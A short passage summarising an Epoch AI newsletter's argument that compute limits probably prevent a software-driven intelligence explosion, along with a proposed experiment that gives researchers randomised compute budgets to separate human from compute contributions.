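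Epoch AI's newsletter argues that an explosion probably won't happen because of the need for compute, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year at about 15%. The main uncertainty is how far researchers can get without more compute. Ho and Whitfill propose testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve an algorithm. This could separate the contribution of people from that of compute, which is hard to do with past data because both grew together. But checking whether the improvements still work in the largest models would require paying for training runs of that size.
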